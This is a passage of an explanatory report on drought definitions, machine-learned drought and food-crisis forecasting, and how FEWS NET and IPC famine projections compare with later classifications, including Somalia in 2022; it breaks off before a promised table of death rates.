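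Mark Svoboda, who helped found the Monitor, replied in Smith's article that the Monitor was meant to assess current drought and was "never intended to be a climate change indicator". He said that earlier dry periods lasting decades gave way to wetter ones, and that nobody yet knows whether this one will. Many of the Monitor's data sources have short records. If the Monitor's definition of normal changed, the government would also have to change the aid rules that depend on it.

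The study suggested adding a class above D4 or extending the baseline to include the wetter years before 2000. Smith reports that a longer baseline would reduce the frequency of extremes. This holds for the average over the whole longer period, because the wetter decades would contain little D4. But including those decades would also raise normal rainfall, so today's dry seasons would score as more extreme. The Montana researchers' moving window would make them score as less extreme.

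### A drought, or a drier climate?

Lisonbee and colleagues distinguish drought, which ends, from aridification, a long-term shift to a drier climate. In a drying region, droughts become more frequent if they are defined as events that were rare in the past, but their frequency stays the same by definition if they are defined as events that are rare in the current climate. In the invented district, droughts occur one year in three under the first definition and one year in 15 under the second.

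The two definitions suit different decisions. An insurer setting a premium needs to know how rare a season is now. An aid agency needs to know how much harm it does, and a season with 60 mm of rain does the same damage to maize whatever its SPI. Lisonbee and colleagues similarly argue that in a drying climate, comparing a season with the wetter past exaggerates how abnormal it is, but may still measure its severity correctly if people have not adapted. Once farmers in the invented district switch from maize to a hardier crop, the old reference overstates the damage too. Adaptation can greatly reduce harm. In the US Southern Plains, the drought of the 1950s was physically worse than that of the 1930s but did less economic and social harm.

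Whether normal rainfall has changed also affects what a government should do. If it hasn't changed but droughts last longer, more water storage may be enough. If the climate has become drier, people may have to use less water permanently. According to research that Lisonbee and colleagues cite, spending on the main US drought programme for livestock farmers could rise by 45 to 135 percent by 2100 if drought measures don't account for climate change. Some of that money would cover real losses, but a programme designed for rare disasters would be paying for a permanent condition.

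One proposed test is that a dry period was a drought if the affected community or ecosystem can return to its previous state. But the answer is only known afterwards, and the same dry period could be a drought for a city with deep reservoirs and aridification for a grassland. Climate models offer some guidance for the American Southwest. *Dynamics of Future Soil Moisture Drought in Southwest North America* (Seager, Ting and colleagues, 2025) reports that models project a decline in summer soil moisture as greenhouse gases rise. This weakens the case for waiting for wetter conditions to return there, though it does not rule out wet decades.

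Lisonbee and colleagues picked ten research priorities from a list of 172. The first is how to allow for a changing climate while still sampling the full range of droughts, which involves a trade-off between short and long records. The second is how measured drought relates to its actual effects as farming and technology change. Lower priorities include a side-by-side comparison of drought indicators, an agreed length of time after which a drying trend counts as aridification, and drought-response thresholds that adjust to the climate. The researchers doubt that any single reference period will suit every use.

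### Training a model on a drought index

Machine-learned drought models usually forecast an index or a drought class, so they learn the definition of normal built into that target. Tests on held-out years cannot reveal a problem with the definition, because the test data use it too.

*DroughtCast* (2021), from a team led by the University of Montana, is an early example. It forecasts the Drought Monitor's classes up to 12 weeks ahead for each 9 km square of the contiguous United States. It uses 30 weeks of weather, soil moisture and plant growth data, plus the Monitor's recent classes. One recurrent neural network, a type that reads data in time order, compresses this history into a list of numbers, and another turns the list into 12 weekly forecasts. The researchers trained ten copies of the model on data from 2003 to 2020, holding out the years 2007, 2014 and 2017, as well as some regions.

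The table gives the mean squared error of the ten copies' median forecast, in squared drought classes.

| Lead time | Training data | Unseen regions, same years | Unseen years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 4 weeks | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 8 weeks | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 12 weeks | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.56 |

At 12 weeks, the error in unseen years is four times that in the training data, but the error in unseen regions is barely higher than in familiar ones. The typical error in an unseen year is about three-quarters of a class. The table has no persistence baseline, which would forecast that the current state will continue. This is a serious gap because the Monitor changes slowly and its current class was by far the model's most important input.

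The hardest test was the 2017 drought in the northern Great Plains. *Flash Drought*, from the US government's drought information service (NIDIS), reports that the region was mostly drought-free in May and had severe to extreme drought by July. Forecasters did not predict how quickly the drought would develop or how severe it would become, and US farm losses exceeded $2.6 billion. *DroughtCast*'s training data contained no extreme (D3) or exceptional (D4) drought in North Dakota or northern Montana.

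The team ran the model on data up to 13 June, a week before D3 first appeared on the map. The median forecast showed the drought spreading but missed almost all of the D3 area. The highest of the ten forecasts for each square matched the D3 area closely but missed the D4 that followed. In a second run, on data up to 11 July, the median again missed D4, while the highest forecast predicted it over too small an area.

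The researchers conclude that the highest forecast successfully predicted the drought. They suggest that it may suit a climate with more extremes, but acknowledge that it may be biased towards extremes. However, a forecaster in June 2017 would have had to choose it over the median in advance. It would also raise false alarms in other summers, which the case study does not count.

*DroughtCast* made its largest errors in the south-eastern drought of 2007, which followed almost two years of low rainfall. The researchers attribute these errors to the lack of similar droughts in the training data. The model's 30-week memory may also have contributed, since it was too short to cover most of the dry period.

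The Monitor's definition of drought is also built into *DroughtCast*. If the Monitor switched to a moving 30-year baseline, the model would keep predicting the old classes until someone retrained it. *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* (2026) recommends an experiment that would measure such effects by comparing how much a forecast changes when the target is replaced with how much it changes when the model is replaced.

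A newer system with a similar name, River DroughtCast, forecasts low river flows up to 90 days ahead. The US Geological Survey launched it in spring 2026 (USGS, *New AI tool forecasts drought 90 days ahead nationwide*, 2026). Its developers, Hammond, Goodling and colleagues, report their tests in *Machine learning generated streamflow drought forecasts for the conterminous United States (CONUS)* (2026). They trained neural networks and tree models on data from 3,219 river gauges for 2000 to 2020 and compared them with persistence. The models were better than persistence at predicting low flows and when a drought would begin or end. But they were generally worse at placing a river in the right severity class, and their forecasts of severe drought had predictive power only one to four weeks ahead. The models predict flow as a percentile of each river's usual flow for the time of year, so their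 target also depends on which years are used to define usual flow.

Ahnaf and Sarkar tested five models that forecast the SPEI in Bangladesh one to three months ahead. They trained the models on data from 1980 to 2018, tested them on 2019 to 2024, and measured skill on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming current conditions persist and 1 is perfect. The best models reproduced which of the country's eight divisions were driest in the worst drought month, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.93. But correlation ignores the overall level, so forecasts that understated the drought everywhere could score just as well.

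XGBoost, a tree method, had the highest skill in the study, 0.44, when forecasting the three-month SPEI three months ahead, but it predicted none of the 119 drought months. Skill was measured against persistence, which does very badly at that lead time because the index no longer shares any weather with its current value. Forecasting normal conditions every month would score about 0.5 in an average period without ever giving a warning. Ahnaf and Sarkar conclude that forecasters should check how many droughts a model detects as well as its skill. The six-month SPEI was the only version for which the models beat persistence significantly and detected as many droughts as persistence did at all three lead times.

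Ahnaf and Sarkar included the test years in their reference period, a common practice. *Snow Changes Drought Characterization but Not Drought Predictability* (2026), an Ohio study that describes itself as leakage-free, meaning that no test information reached the model, also uses its whole study period as the reference. To see whether including the test years mattered, Ahnaf and Sarkar recalculated the index with a reference period of 1980 to 2018 and retrained one model. Its skill changed only from 0.350 to 0.354, and the old and new indices had correlations above 0.99.

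So using the test years did not inflate that model's score. But the check does not show that the reference fits the current climate, because it removed only six of 45 years and a correlation cannot detect a constant shift. In the invented district, the old and recent scores differ by 1 every year, so they correlate perfectly. In Bangladesh, an SPEI of −1 or below should occur about 16 percent of the time. In the test years it occurred 21 percent of the time for the three-month index and 35 percent for the twelve-month one. Six years are too few to tell a drier climate from a run of dry years.

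*Lightweight Wrappers for Adapting Time Series Foundation Models to Regional Drought Forecasting* (2026) found that general-purpose forecasting models, pretrained on many kinds of time series, predicted the SPEI in South Australia better than most models trained for the task. But the meaning of the index they predict still depends on its reference period.

A drought model can be trained without a reference period. IT-Drought, a neural network that Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) present in *Deep learning for flash drought forecasting and interpretation*, forecasts soil moisture, and the researchers apply drought thresholds afterwards. If normal conditions change, an analyst can recalculate the thresholds without retraining the network. Its soil moisture forecasts were useful up to 42 days ahead on average across the contiguous United States, but its forecasts of flash droughts, which develop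 within weeks, were useful only up to 11 days ahead. The network could still fail in soils drier than any in its training data, which cover part of the period from 1979 to 2022.

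## Machine-learned forecasts of food crises

Most machine-learned models of food crises are trained on IPC phases, so they depend on analysts' judgement, much as drought models depend on a reference period. They also have to combine data on weather, prices and war, any of which can move outside its past range.

### A table of districts and months

Developers start with a table in which each row is one district in one month. The columns hold what was known at the time, such as recent rain, vegetation, food prices, the number of violent incidents and the district's last recorded phase. Another column holds the outcome to predict, for example whether the district was in Phase 3 (Crisis) or worse three months later.

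*A monthly sub-national Harmonized Food Insecurity Dataset* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2025) merges FEWS NET's classifications with those of the IPC and the Cadre Harmonisé, the IPC's West African counterpart. The sources draw their areas along different boundaries, so the dataset matches each area to the standard district it overlaps most. It records a FEWS NET phase only for the month that phase describes, but repeats an IPC phase for every month in which the analysis stayed valid.

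For their 2026 study, Machefer and colleagues added 83 possible inputs. They averaged rainfall over a whole year, because rain over the last three months would be a poor input in a district's dry season, when nothing is growing. The average gives a ten-day period more weight if it is recent and if much of the district's cropland is normally in use then. The table covers 80 countries from 2007 to 2024, but IPC classifications exist for only 49 of them and FEWS NET classifications for 28. Each system's classifications are missing from more than 80 percent of the rows, and developers can neither train nor test a model on those rows.

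Most developers then use boosted trees. The algorithm builds a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones, and converts the sum of their outputs into a probability of crisis. A forecast counts as an alert if this probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Some versions accept rows with missing inputs, which helps in countries where surveys have lapsed.

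### Scoring the alerts

Suppose a model makes 1,000 district forecasts, and 250 of those districts turn out to be in crisis. The model issues 300 alerts, of which 210 are correct.

precision = correct alerts / all alerts = 210 / 300 = 0.70

recall = correct alerts / all crises = 210 / 250 = 0.84

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.76. Precision shows how much aid would go to false alarms, and recall shows how many crises the alerts would cover. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises this trade-off across all thresholds. A perfect model scores 1, and one that ranks districts at random scores roughly the share of districts in crisis, which is 0.25 in this example. A PR-AUC of 0.4 is therefore good where 5 percent of districts are in crisis, but about the same as random ranking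 where 40 percent are.

A persistence baseline issues an alert for every district already in crisis. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 districts were in crisis when the forecast was made. Of these, 210 stayed in crisis and 40 recovered, while 40 other districts fell into crisis. The baseline's precision and recall are then both 210/250, or 0.84. It beats the model on precision and equals it on recall without predicting any of the 40 new crises. If the model predicted 20 of those, an aid agency would probably prefer the model despite its lower F1.

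A persistence forecast, which assumes the last known IPC phase will continue, is hard to beat because hunger usually changes slowly. Repeating a phase across several months of data can also inflate the forecast's accuracy. The last known phase and the phase three months later can then come from the same analysis, which makes the forecast automatically correct.

### Two classification systems, 80 countries

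Machefer and colleagues compared six kinds of model in a walk-forward test, predicting four months at a time from earlier data. TabPFN, the tabular foundation model that extrapolates poorly in simple experiments, did best, closely followed by a version of boosted trees. They also reported the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for crisis, 0 for none). On the IPC data, both models had lower, and so better, scores than persistence. On FEWS NET's data, the boosted trees' advantage was statistically significant only in areas that moved into or out of crisis at some point.

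Part of this advantage comes from the score itself. Persistence forecasts only 0 or 100 percent, so it takes the maximum penalty whenever it is wrong. A forecaster who knows that persistence is wrong a fraction e of the time could hedge by giving each district a probability e of changing. The expected Brier score is then:

(1 − e) × e² + e × (1 − e)² = e(1 − e)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the study's error rates for persistence.

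| Areas tested, three months ahead | TabPFN | Boosted trees | Persistence | Hedged persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPC, all areas | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| IPC, areas that change | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| FEWS NET, all areas | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| FEWS NET, areas that change | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

TabPFN still does best in every row, but by at most 0.03. The boosted trees do slightly worse than hedged persistence on FEWS NET's data. The comparison slightly favors persistence, since a forecaster would have to estimate e from earlier years. F1 scores, which ignore probabilities, show a similar pattern. In areas that change, persistence scored 0.74 on both IPC and FEWS NET data. TabPFN scored 0.79 and the trees 0.77 on IPC data, and both models scored 0.72 on FEWS NET's. So the models add some skill over persistence, but much less than their headline scores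 suggest. Restricting the test to areas that change doesn't isolate new crises, because persistence is still right 74 to 80 percent of the time there.

The researchers also tried to directly predict escalations, in which a district enters crisis or an existing crisis gets worse, and Emergencies (Phase 4 or worse). Escalations made up 3 to 5 percent of the cases in a typical test period and Emergencies 2 to 4 percent. No model predicted either satisfactorily, and the rest of the study covers only whether a district is in crisis.

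### Scores that rise with the number of crises

The boosted trees' overall PR-AUC was 0.885 on IPC data and 0.876 on FEWS NET data. PR-AUC varied widely between countries and was generally higher where crisis was more common. The rank correlation between a country's PR-AUC and its share of cases in crisis was above 0.92 for the IPC and 0.56 for FEWS NET.

| Country | Classification | Share in crisis | PR-AUC |
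|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | FEWS NET | 92% | 0.96 |
| Afghanistan | IPC | 91% | 0.96 |
| Afghanistan | FEWS NET | 29% | 0.40 |
| Malawi | IPC | 10% | 0.44 |
| Malawi | FEWS NET | 10% | 0.19 |
| Nigeria | IPC | 9% | 0.43 |
| Kenya | FEWS NET | 9% | 0.81 |
| Nigeria | FEWS NET | 6.5% | 0.69 |
| Chad | IPC | 7% | 0.10 |

Some of this correlation is built into the measure, because a random ranking also scores higher where crisis is common. In South Sudan, the model's 0.96 is barely better than the random score of 0.92. Its F1 there was 0.957, with a threshold that the researchers chose using the test data, while issuing an alert for every district every month would have scored 0.956.

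The rarity of crises cannot be the only reason a model scores poorly. Machefer and colleagues attribute Nigeria's weak IPC score of 0.43, despite more than 11,000 test cases, to the rarity of crisis there. But the random score is only 0.09, and the same kind of model scored 0.69 on FEWS NET's data for Nigeria, where crisis was rarer still. Kenya and Malawi have nearly the same share of cases in crisis under FEWS NET, but the scores were 0.81 for Kenya and 0.19 for Malawi. One possible factor is whether crises recur in the same districts, as they may in Kenya, or move around with each year's harvest, as they may in Malawi.

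The two scores for Afghanistan show how much a score depends on the years in the record. The IPC's record begins in 2017, when crisis was already common, whereas FEWS NET's begins in 2011. A model could score 0.96 or 0.40 in the same country with no difference in its ability to spot a deterioration.

The scores also barely fell as the lead time rose from three months to six and nine. That would be expected if the models mainly identify places where hunger is chronic, since the set of such places changes little in nine months. A model that relied on recent shocks would normally lose skill as the lead time grew.

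### Good predictors and actual causes

Machefer and colleagues used SHAP to measure how much each input contributed to the boosted trees' predictions. They separately estimated which inputs cause crises. For each input, they defined a shock as a month at least one standard deviation worse than usual for that district, and compared the chance of crisis three months after a shock with the chance three months after other months in the same district. They adjusted for factors that could affect both the input and the chance of crisis, such as weather when estimating the effect of conflict. Their method combines a model of the outcome with a model of how likely the shock was, and gives a correct estimate if either model is right.

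The table gives each input's average contribution to the forecasts and the estimated effect of a shock, in percentage points.

| Input | Contribution (SHAP) | Effect, IPC | Effect, FEWS NET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food price level | 2.71 | not significant | no estimate |
| INFORM Risk Index | 2.05 | no estimate | no estimate |
| Low annual rainfall | 1.63 | +1.9 | not significant |
| Food price spike | 0.59 | +1.0 | not significant |
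| Dry soil | 0.41 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Conflict events (ACLED data) | 0.35 | +1.7 | +2.1 |
| Recorded drought disasters | 0.24 | not significant | +4.6 |
| Conflict events (UCDP data) | 0.16 | +4.9 | +3.4 |

The INFORM Risk Index, an annual national score for the risk of humanitarian disaster, is the second most useful predictor. It changes so little within a country that the researchers could not estimate its effect. Conflict events contribute least to the forecasts but have some of the largest effects. The researchers say that weather is the only category in which the strongest predictor is also a cause, though the effect of low rainfall is not significant in FEWS NET's data.

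These estimates are fairly fragile. An unmeasured factor that made both shocks and crises 1.2 to 1.4 times as likely could account for the IPC results, and one that made them 1.5 to 2.0 times as likely could account for the FEWS NET results. The estimates still support the researchers' warning that an aid agency should not treat SHAP rankings as a list of problems to fix. The rankings also matter for forecasting under distribution shift, because an input that separates chronically hungry places from others works only as long as the same places stay hungry. It helps little in predicting when a new place is about to join them.

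### Crisis onsets in the Horn of Africa

*Predicting Food-Security Crises in the Horn of Africa Using Machine Learning* (Busker, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2024) measured how many new crises its models correctly predicted. The study trained boosted trees on FEWS NET's classifications of 213 districts in Kenya, Somalia and Ethiopia from 2009 to 2019 and tested them on 2019 to 2022. It used separate models for herding, mixed and crop-farming areas. The test period included most of the 2020–2023 drought, the region's worst in 40 years.

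The models predicted the phase with an R² of 0.72 one month ahead and above 0.6 up to three months ahead. They were much worse at predicting onsets, when a district moves from below Phase 3 to Phase 3 or worse. Up to three months ahead, they predicted 20 percent of the 96 onsets in herding areas, 20 to 50 percent of the 22 in mixed areas and none of the 35 in crop-farming areas. FEWS NET's analysts did better in the crop-farming areas, for which the researchers did not have reliable harvest data.

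These hit rates slightly understate performance, since the researchers counted a crisis predicted one assessment too early as a miss. The false-alarm rate of about 5 percent makes the alerts look more reliable than they were, because it is a share of all the cases in which no crisis began. If each of the 82 herding districts had about ten assessments in the test period, there were some 720 such cases and about 36 false alarms, compared with 19 onsets caught. Only about one alert in three would then have been correct.

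Performance dropped sharply at four months, when the models no longer had the last recorded phase. They also consistently underestimated Phase 4. The models had therefore learned much more about how hunger persists than about how it starts.

### Two models with higher scores

The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) reports much higher recall. According to CGIAR's *As famine data dries up, can AI step in?*, the IFPRI model identified 94.1 percent of cases in Phase 3 or worse. Its precision was 77.5 percent, so 22.5 percent of the predicted crises were false alarms.

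IFPRI has since extended the model to 52 countries, trained it on data from 2022 to 2024 and tested it on 2025. The Food Security Portal's *Predicting Food Crisis*, updated in July 2026, reports 92.9 percent recall and 61 percent precision for estimates of current conditions, so 39 percent of alerts were false. Three months ahead, recall was 87.4 percent and precision about 70 percent. Precision does not usually improve with lead time, and the two tests may have covered different areas.

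The portal's accuracy figures should give the share of all forecasts that were right. Given the recall and precision reported for current conditions, accuracy cannot be below 0.58, but the portal gives 0.55. The figure may measure something else, such as whether the model predicted the exact phase. At three months, the reported accuracy of 0.63 is about the lowest that the recall and precision allow. If it does refer to the alerts, the model issued a false alert for almost every area that was not in crisis, and about 72 percent of areas were in crisis. An agency could then have reached a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 100 percent by issuing an alert everywhere. IFPRI could settle the question by publishing the share of areas in crisis and the scores of a persistence baseline.

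Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger (2023), in *Predicting food crises using news streams*, added news coverage as a new kind of input. They searched 11.2 million English-language articles for phrases that writers link to hunger, and kept the 167 that helped predict IPC phases in 2009–10. For each district and month, they calculated the share of articles mentioning each phrase. A random forest used these shares to predict the phase three months ahead in 21 countries.

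An outbreak in this study is a rise to Phase 3 or worse that lasts at least two assessments. The table shows how many outbreaks each version predicted when one alert in five was false.

| Inputs | Outbreaks caught, of 1,852 | Outbreaks reaching Phase 4 or 5, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, vegetation, prices, conflict and land | 1,145 | 26 |
| News | 1,432 | 33 |
| Both | 1,677 | 43 |

The combined model caught 91 percent of outbreaks, with roughly 420 false alarms. These figures probably overstate what a forecaster could have achieved. An alert required a high predicted phase in both the quarter when the outbreak began and the next one. As the method is described, the forecast for the second quarter uses the phase recorded in the first, which nobody would know three months before an outbreak. The researchers also appear to have chosen the alert thresholds using the test periods. Without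 that hindsight, catching the same number of outbreaks would have meant more false alarms. The comparison between the three versions is more reliable because they all had the same advantages.

This hindsight may explain part of the gap between 91 percent in the news study and 20 percent in the Horn of Africa's herding areas. The test periods also differ. The news study's main results end in February 2020, just before the pandemic and the long drought. *Reading between the lines*, a later article by Balashankar, Zimmer and colleagues, argues for news data because existing forecasts badly underestimated hunger in East Africa after the 2020 lockdowns, but it does not test its own model on that shock. The 167 phrases had to be useful in 2009–10, so a term such as "lockdown" was very unlikely to qualify.

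News can still help with some unfamiliar threats. The fall armyworm, a crop pest from the Americas, reached Africa in 2016. In Yambio, a county in South Sudan, pest-related news peaked five months before the phase rose from 2 to 3, whereas satellite vegetation data gave only one month's notice. Although the insect was new to the region, the model's inputs already included pest-related terms.

### Climate, conflict and prices

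Each of the main drivers of hunger can shift in its own way. The test by Busker and colleagues includes a clear climate shift, an exceptional drought. In herding and mixed areas, a baseline that predicted each district's 2009–2019 average phase for the time of year had a negative R² in 2019–2022. The boosted trees did better, which suggests that inputs such as rain and soil moisture remained informative during the drought. It is hard to say how much the drought itself reduced their accuracy, because the pandemic and the war in Ukraine fell in the same period. The 2026 study does not test its models on southern Africa's record dry spell of 2024, because its data end in May of that year, before the lean season in which most of the resulting hunger occurred.

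The model failed most clearly in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, where war broke out in November 2020. The war appeared in the conflict data immediately, three months before the recorded phase worsened, but the model still badly underestimated the crisis. Busker and colleagues suggest that the model had no comparable example to learn from, because this was the largest conflict in the 2009–2022 data. A tree model can't extrapolate to a larger war, so it treats it like the worst fighting in its training data.

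More examples of large wars might not be enough, because the link between fighting and hunger also varies. Some major attacks, such as the Mogadishu bombings of October 2017, were followed by less hunger, while a siege that blocks food aid may cause a famine with few recorded incidents. The same count of violent events can therefore precede very different levels of hunger, which is concept shift. The researchers conclude that adding a conflict forecast would probably not have helped in Tigray, because the model had not learned the link between fighting and hunger.

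Food prices can drift beyond the range in a model's training data without any crisis. The non-news inputs in Balashankar and colleagues' study include a food price index that is not adjusted for inflation. As the index rises, more and more months fall into the random forest's highest price group, just as future years do when a yield model uses the year as an input. The inputs also include the change in prices over a year, which reduces the problem.

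Sometimes a model's input data stop being available. Maize prices were among the Horn of Africa model's more important inputs, but Kenya's were unavailable after 2020, so they were missing for most of the test. Such gaps may become more common as aid budgets shrink. The University of Maryland's *AI can help predict food crises experts advise caution* reports that funding cuts are pushing warning systems to use AI to save money. It summarises a commentary by Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security*, which warns that AI models can struggle where data are poor and can miss new threats. Its co-authors include the leading researchers on the IFPRI model and the 80-country study.

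### Places with little history of crisis

Climate change may bring food crises to districts that have rarely had one, and current tests provide little evidence of how well the models would predict them. The main studies all split their data by time, so most test districts also appeared in the training data. None reports a test on countries left out of training, which would be the equivalent of the yield studies' tests on unseen regions.

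The countries with few crises in the 2026 study are the nearest substitute. On IPC data, the boosted trees had a PR-AUC of 0.131 in Liberia, where 13.6 percent of cases were in crisis, and 0.018 in Guinea-Bissau, where 3.3 percent were. Both scores are slightly below those of a random ranking. The model did better in Senegal, scoring 0.12 against 0.02 for a random ranking, but that is still far too low for reliable alerts. The exact scores are uncertain because there were only 81 crisis cases in Liberia and 27 in Guinea-Bissau.

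Forecasting a measured quantity instead of an expert classification doesn't remove the problem. *Forecasting trends in food security with real time data* (Herteux, Räth and colleagues, 2023) used the World Food Programme's daily phone surveys to predict the share of households eating poorly in Mali, Nigeria, Syria and Yemen over the next 60 days. Its best model, a neural network in which only the last layer is trained, outperformed the others most when conditions worsened sharply. But most of the 60-day periods in the data were stable, so the model had few such cases to learn from.

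A more informative test would score only districts that were below Phase 3 when the forecast was made. A persistence forecast would then have a recall of zero, and a model could not improve its score by identifying a crisis already under way. The test would also need to hold out whole countries and report the number of false alarms per correct alert.

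## How famine projections are checked against what happened

No single instrument measures hunger the way a rain gauge measures rainfall, so evaluators compare a famine projection with the IPC phase that analysts assign once the projected months arrive. That later classification is also a judgement, often based on surveys with conflicting results.

*Anatomy of a famine* gives an example from Ayod County, South Sudan, in 2017, where analysts had three surveys from the same few months. One found hunger at the level of Phase 5, another covered only a limited area, and in the third, more than half of the sampled clusters had received food aid within the previous two weeks. The third survey initially found 2.03 non-injury deaths per 10,000 people a day, just above the famine threshold of 2. The final report gave 1.89, below the threshold, because the survey team had extended the period it covered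 from 107 to 126 days. The two figures imply a rate of about 1.1 in the 19 extra days.

### How often projections match later classifications

Evaluators compare each of FEWS NET's projections with the map of current phases in a later report. Backer and Billing (2021) did this in *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* for 25 African countries from 2009 to 2020, using a grid of squares about 55 km across. The projected phase matched the later one 84 percent of the time. Accuracy fell sharply as hunger became more severe, and the projections tended to overstate how severe it was.

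*An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (Bertetti and colleagues, 2024) found 78 percent agreement in 24 African countries and Yemen, using reports from 2016 onwards. The six-point difference from the earlier result doesn't mean that accuracy has fallen by that much, because the methods differ. The evaluation counted each combination of district and livelihood zone (an area where people get food and income in similar ways) once, whereas a grid counts a large zone many times. Within the evaluation's own data, accuracy fell by about 3 percent after 2019.

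They also tested some simple rules. A persistence baseline, which assumes the phase won't change, was right 76 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for FEWS NET. Repeating the phase from the same season a year earlier was right 67 percent of the time. FEWS NET has more skill than its two-point lead over persistence suggests, because persistence misses every change, and phases changed in 24 percent of cases. If FEWS NET's analysts wrongly predicted a change in, say, 10 percent of the stable cases, they must have got about 40 percent of the changes right to reach 78 percent overall.

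Accuracy also varied between countries. It was about 92 percent in Uganda, which is in Phase 1 most of the time, but 60 percent in South Sudan and 57 percent in Somalia. In Somalia, some of the worst projections came in the second half of 2019, when analysts were wrong about the rainfall. After a long drought, rain far above average caused floods that drove people from their homes. Across all countries, the largest drop in accuracy came in mid-2020, when analysts overestimated how quickly the pandemic would worsen hunger.

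*Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action* (Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues, 2026) compares FEWS NET's projections with the IPC's for Somalia's districts between 2017 and 2025.

| | FEWS NET | IPC |
|---|---|---|
| Usual lead time | 4–8 months | 1–6 months |
| Projection periods scored | 24 | 12 |
| Projection matched the later phase | 61.8% | 64.5% |
| Projection too severe | 26.6% | 22.0% |
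| Projection too mild | 11.6% | 13.6% |
| Average projected phase | 2.43 | 2.30 |
| Average current phase | 2.26 | 2.28 |

The IPC's projections were slightly more accurate, but FEWS NET was usually projecting further ahead, so the difference doesn't show that the IPC's process is better. The researchers also had to compare FEWS NET's projections with the first month of the projected period but the IPC's with the month after the period ended, so any real change in that month counts as an IPC error. The IPC data lack three assessments between June 2021 and July 2022, during a severe drought.

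For both systems, fewer than half of the projections of Phase 3 or Phase 4 matched the later classification. Projections of Phase 4 were followed more often by a milder phase than by Phase 4. Seyffer and colleagues consider this tendency to overestimate reasonable for a warning service, since people can die if a crisis is missed. But caution may not be the only cause, because the largest overestimates came towards the end of droughts or just after them. This suggests that analysts expected the damage to last longer than it did.

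FEWS NET and the IPC differed most in how often they projected the worst phases. In some southern and central districts, FEWS NET projected Phase 4 or 5 in 20 to 30 percent of months, while the IPC did so in no more than 10 percent. An aid fund that pays out on a projection of Phase 4 would therefore have paid out much more often in those districts if it had used FEWS NET rather than the IPC.

### Overstated projections, understated counts

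A 2025 study in *Nature Food*, led by Erin Lentz of the University of Texas at Austin, found that the IPC undercounts hungry people, which seems to contradict these results. According to the University of Illinois' *Global measures consistently underestimate food insecurity*, the IPC asked the researchers in 2021 to evaluate its system. The researchers interviewed about 20 organisations that use the classifications and found that most assumed the IPC exaggerates.

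The researchers then examined nearly 10,000 IPC analyses from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. They found a cluster of areas just below the 20 percent threshold for Phase 3. If analysts had no reason to avoid the threshold, about as many areas should fall just above it as just below. The researchers also used the analysts' indicators to estimate that 293.1 million people were in Phase 3 or worse, compared with the IPC's 226.9 million. The difference of 66.2 million is 23 percent of the researchers' total.

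Kathy Baylis, one of the researchers, thinks analysts undercount when in doubt because they worry about being accused of exaggerating, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*. The undercount seemed larger where the data were noisier, which fits this explanation. The figure of 66.2 million is less certain than the clustering, because the researchers also had to choose how to combine indicators that disagree.

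The findings that projections are too high and counts too low can both be true, because Seyffer and colleagues compared projections with later classifications, while the *Nature Food* study compared classifications with the underlying evidence. For example, analysts might correctly project Phase 3 for a district where 22 percent of people will be in that phase. If the indicators then conflict and a cautious committee settles on 19 percent, below the 20 percent threshold for Phase 3, the map will show Phase 2, and an evaluator will record the correct projection as too severe.

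This means that some of the apparent projection errors are errors in the classifications. It can't explain all the overestimates in Somalia, because many of them were projections of Phase 4 and the *Nature Food* evidence concerns the line between Phases 2 and 3. Machine-learned models trained on those classifications would learn to place the same borderline districts in Phase 2.

### When a warning changes the outcome

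Hope Michelson, another of the *Nature Food* researchers, says of the IPC's analyses that "if they're correct and effective, they're always wrong." Warnings are meant to bring aid, and aid can prevent the hunger that analysts projected.

Aid can prevent a forecast famine, which makes the forecast hard to check. Suppose analysts warn of famine in ten districts, each with a 70 percent chance of famine without extra aid, and the aid that follows cuts that chance to 10 percent. On average, one district has a famine. The average would be the same if the analysts had exaggerated, the chance had been 10 percent all along, and the aid had made no difference. An evaluator who sees only ten warnings and one famine cannot tell whether the forecast was good or exaggerated. Leaving out the districts that received aid doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining ones are those that donors ignored or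 agencies couldn't reach, and they probably differ in other ways too.

### Somalia in 2022

In September 2022, after four failed rainy seasons, Somalia's IPC analysts projected famine for October to December in rural parts of two districts, Baidoa and Burhakaba, and among people who had recently fled to camps in Baidoa. FEWS NET's *Without urgent assistance, Somalia is projected to face its second Famine* (2022) projected famine if urgent aid did not arrive. The IPC's Famine Review Committee, a panel of outside experts, found the projection plausible. One member dissented in part, arguing that deaths in the camps were unlikely to reach the famine threshold.

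The IPC Famine Review Committee set out its assumptions in *Somalia* (2022) and checked the main ones in a second report, *Somalia* (2 December 2022).

| Assumption in September | What the committee found in December |
|---|---|
| Food aid would fall sharply in November and December, with little growth in health and water services | Agencies had expanded aid, faster in some sectors than in others |
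| The October–December rains would be far below average | Rain was below normal, but the shortfall was less severe than forecast |
| Food prices would stay very high or rise | Most prices had stabilised at a high level, but not the price of water |
| Cholera and measles would continue | Measles had killed many people and cholera cases had risen |

The committee did not declare a famine. The projection seems to have failed partly because people acted and partly because the forecast was wrong. The warning could have brought in more aid, although the committee doesn't estimate how much would have arrived anyway. It could not have changed the rain or had much effect on food prices, which in Somalia depend mostly on international markets. The rain forecast may have been wrong by chance, since regional forecasters had put the probability of failed rains at only 65 percent.

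The surveys from July and October show how close the area came to famine. The death rates below are per 10,000 people a day, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

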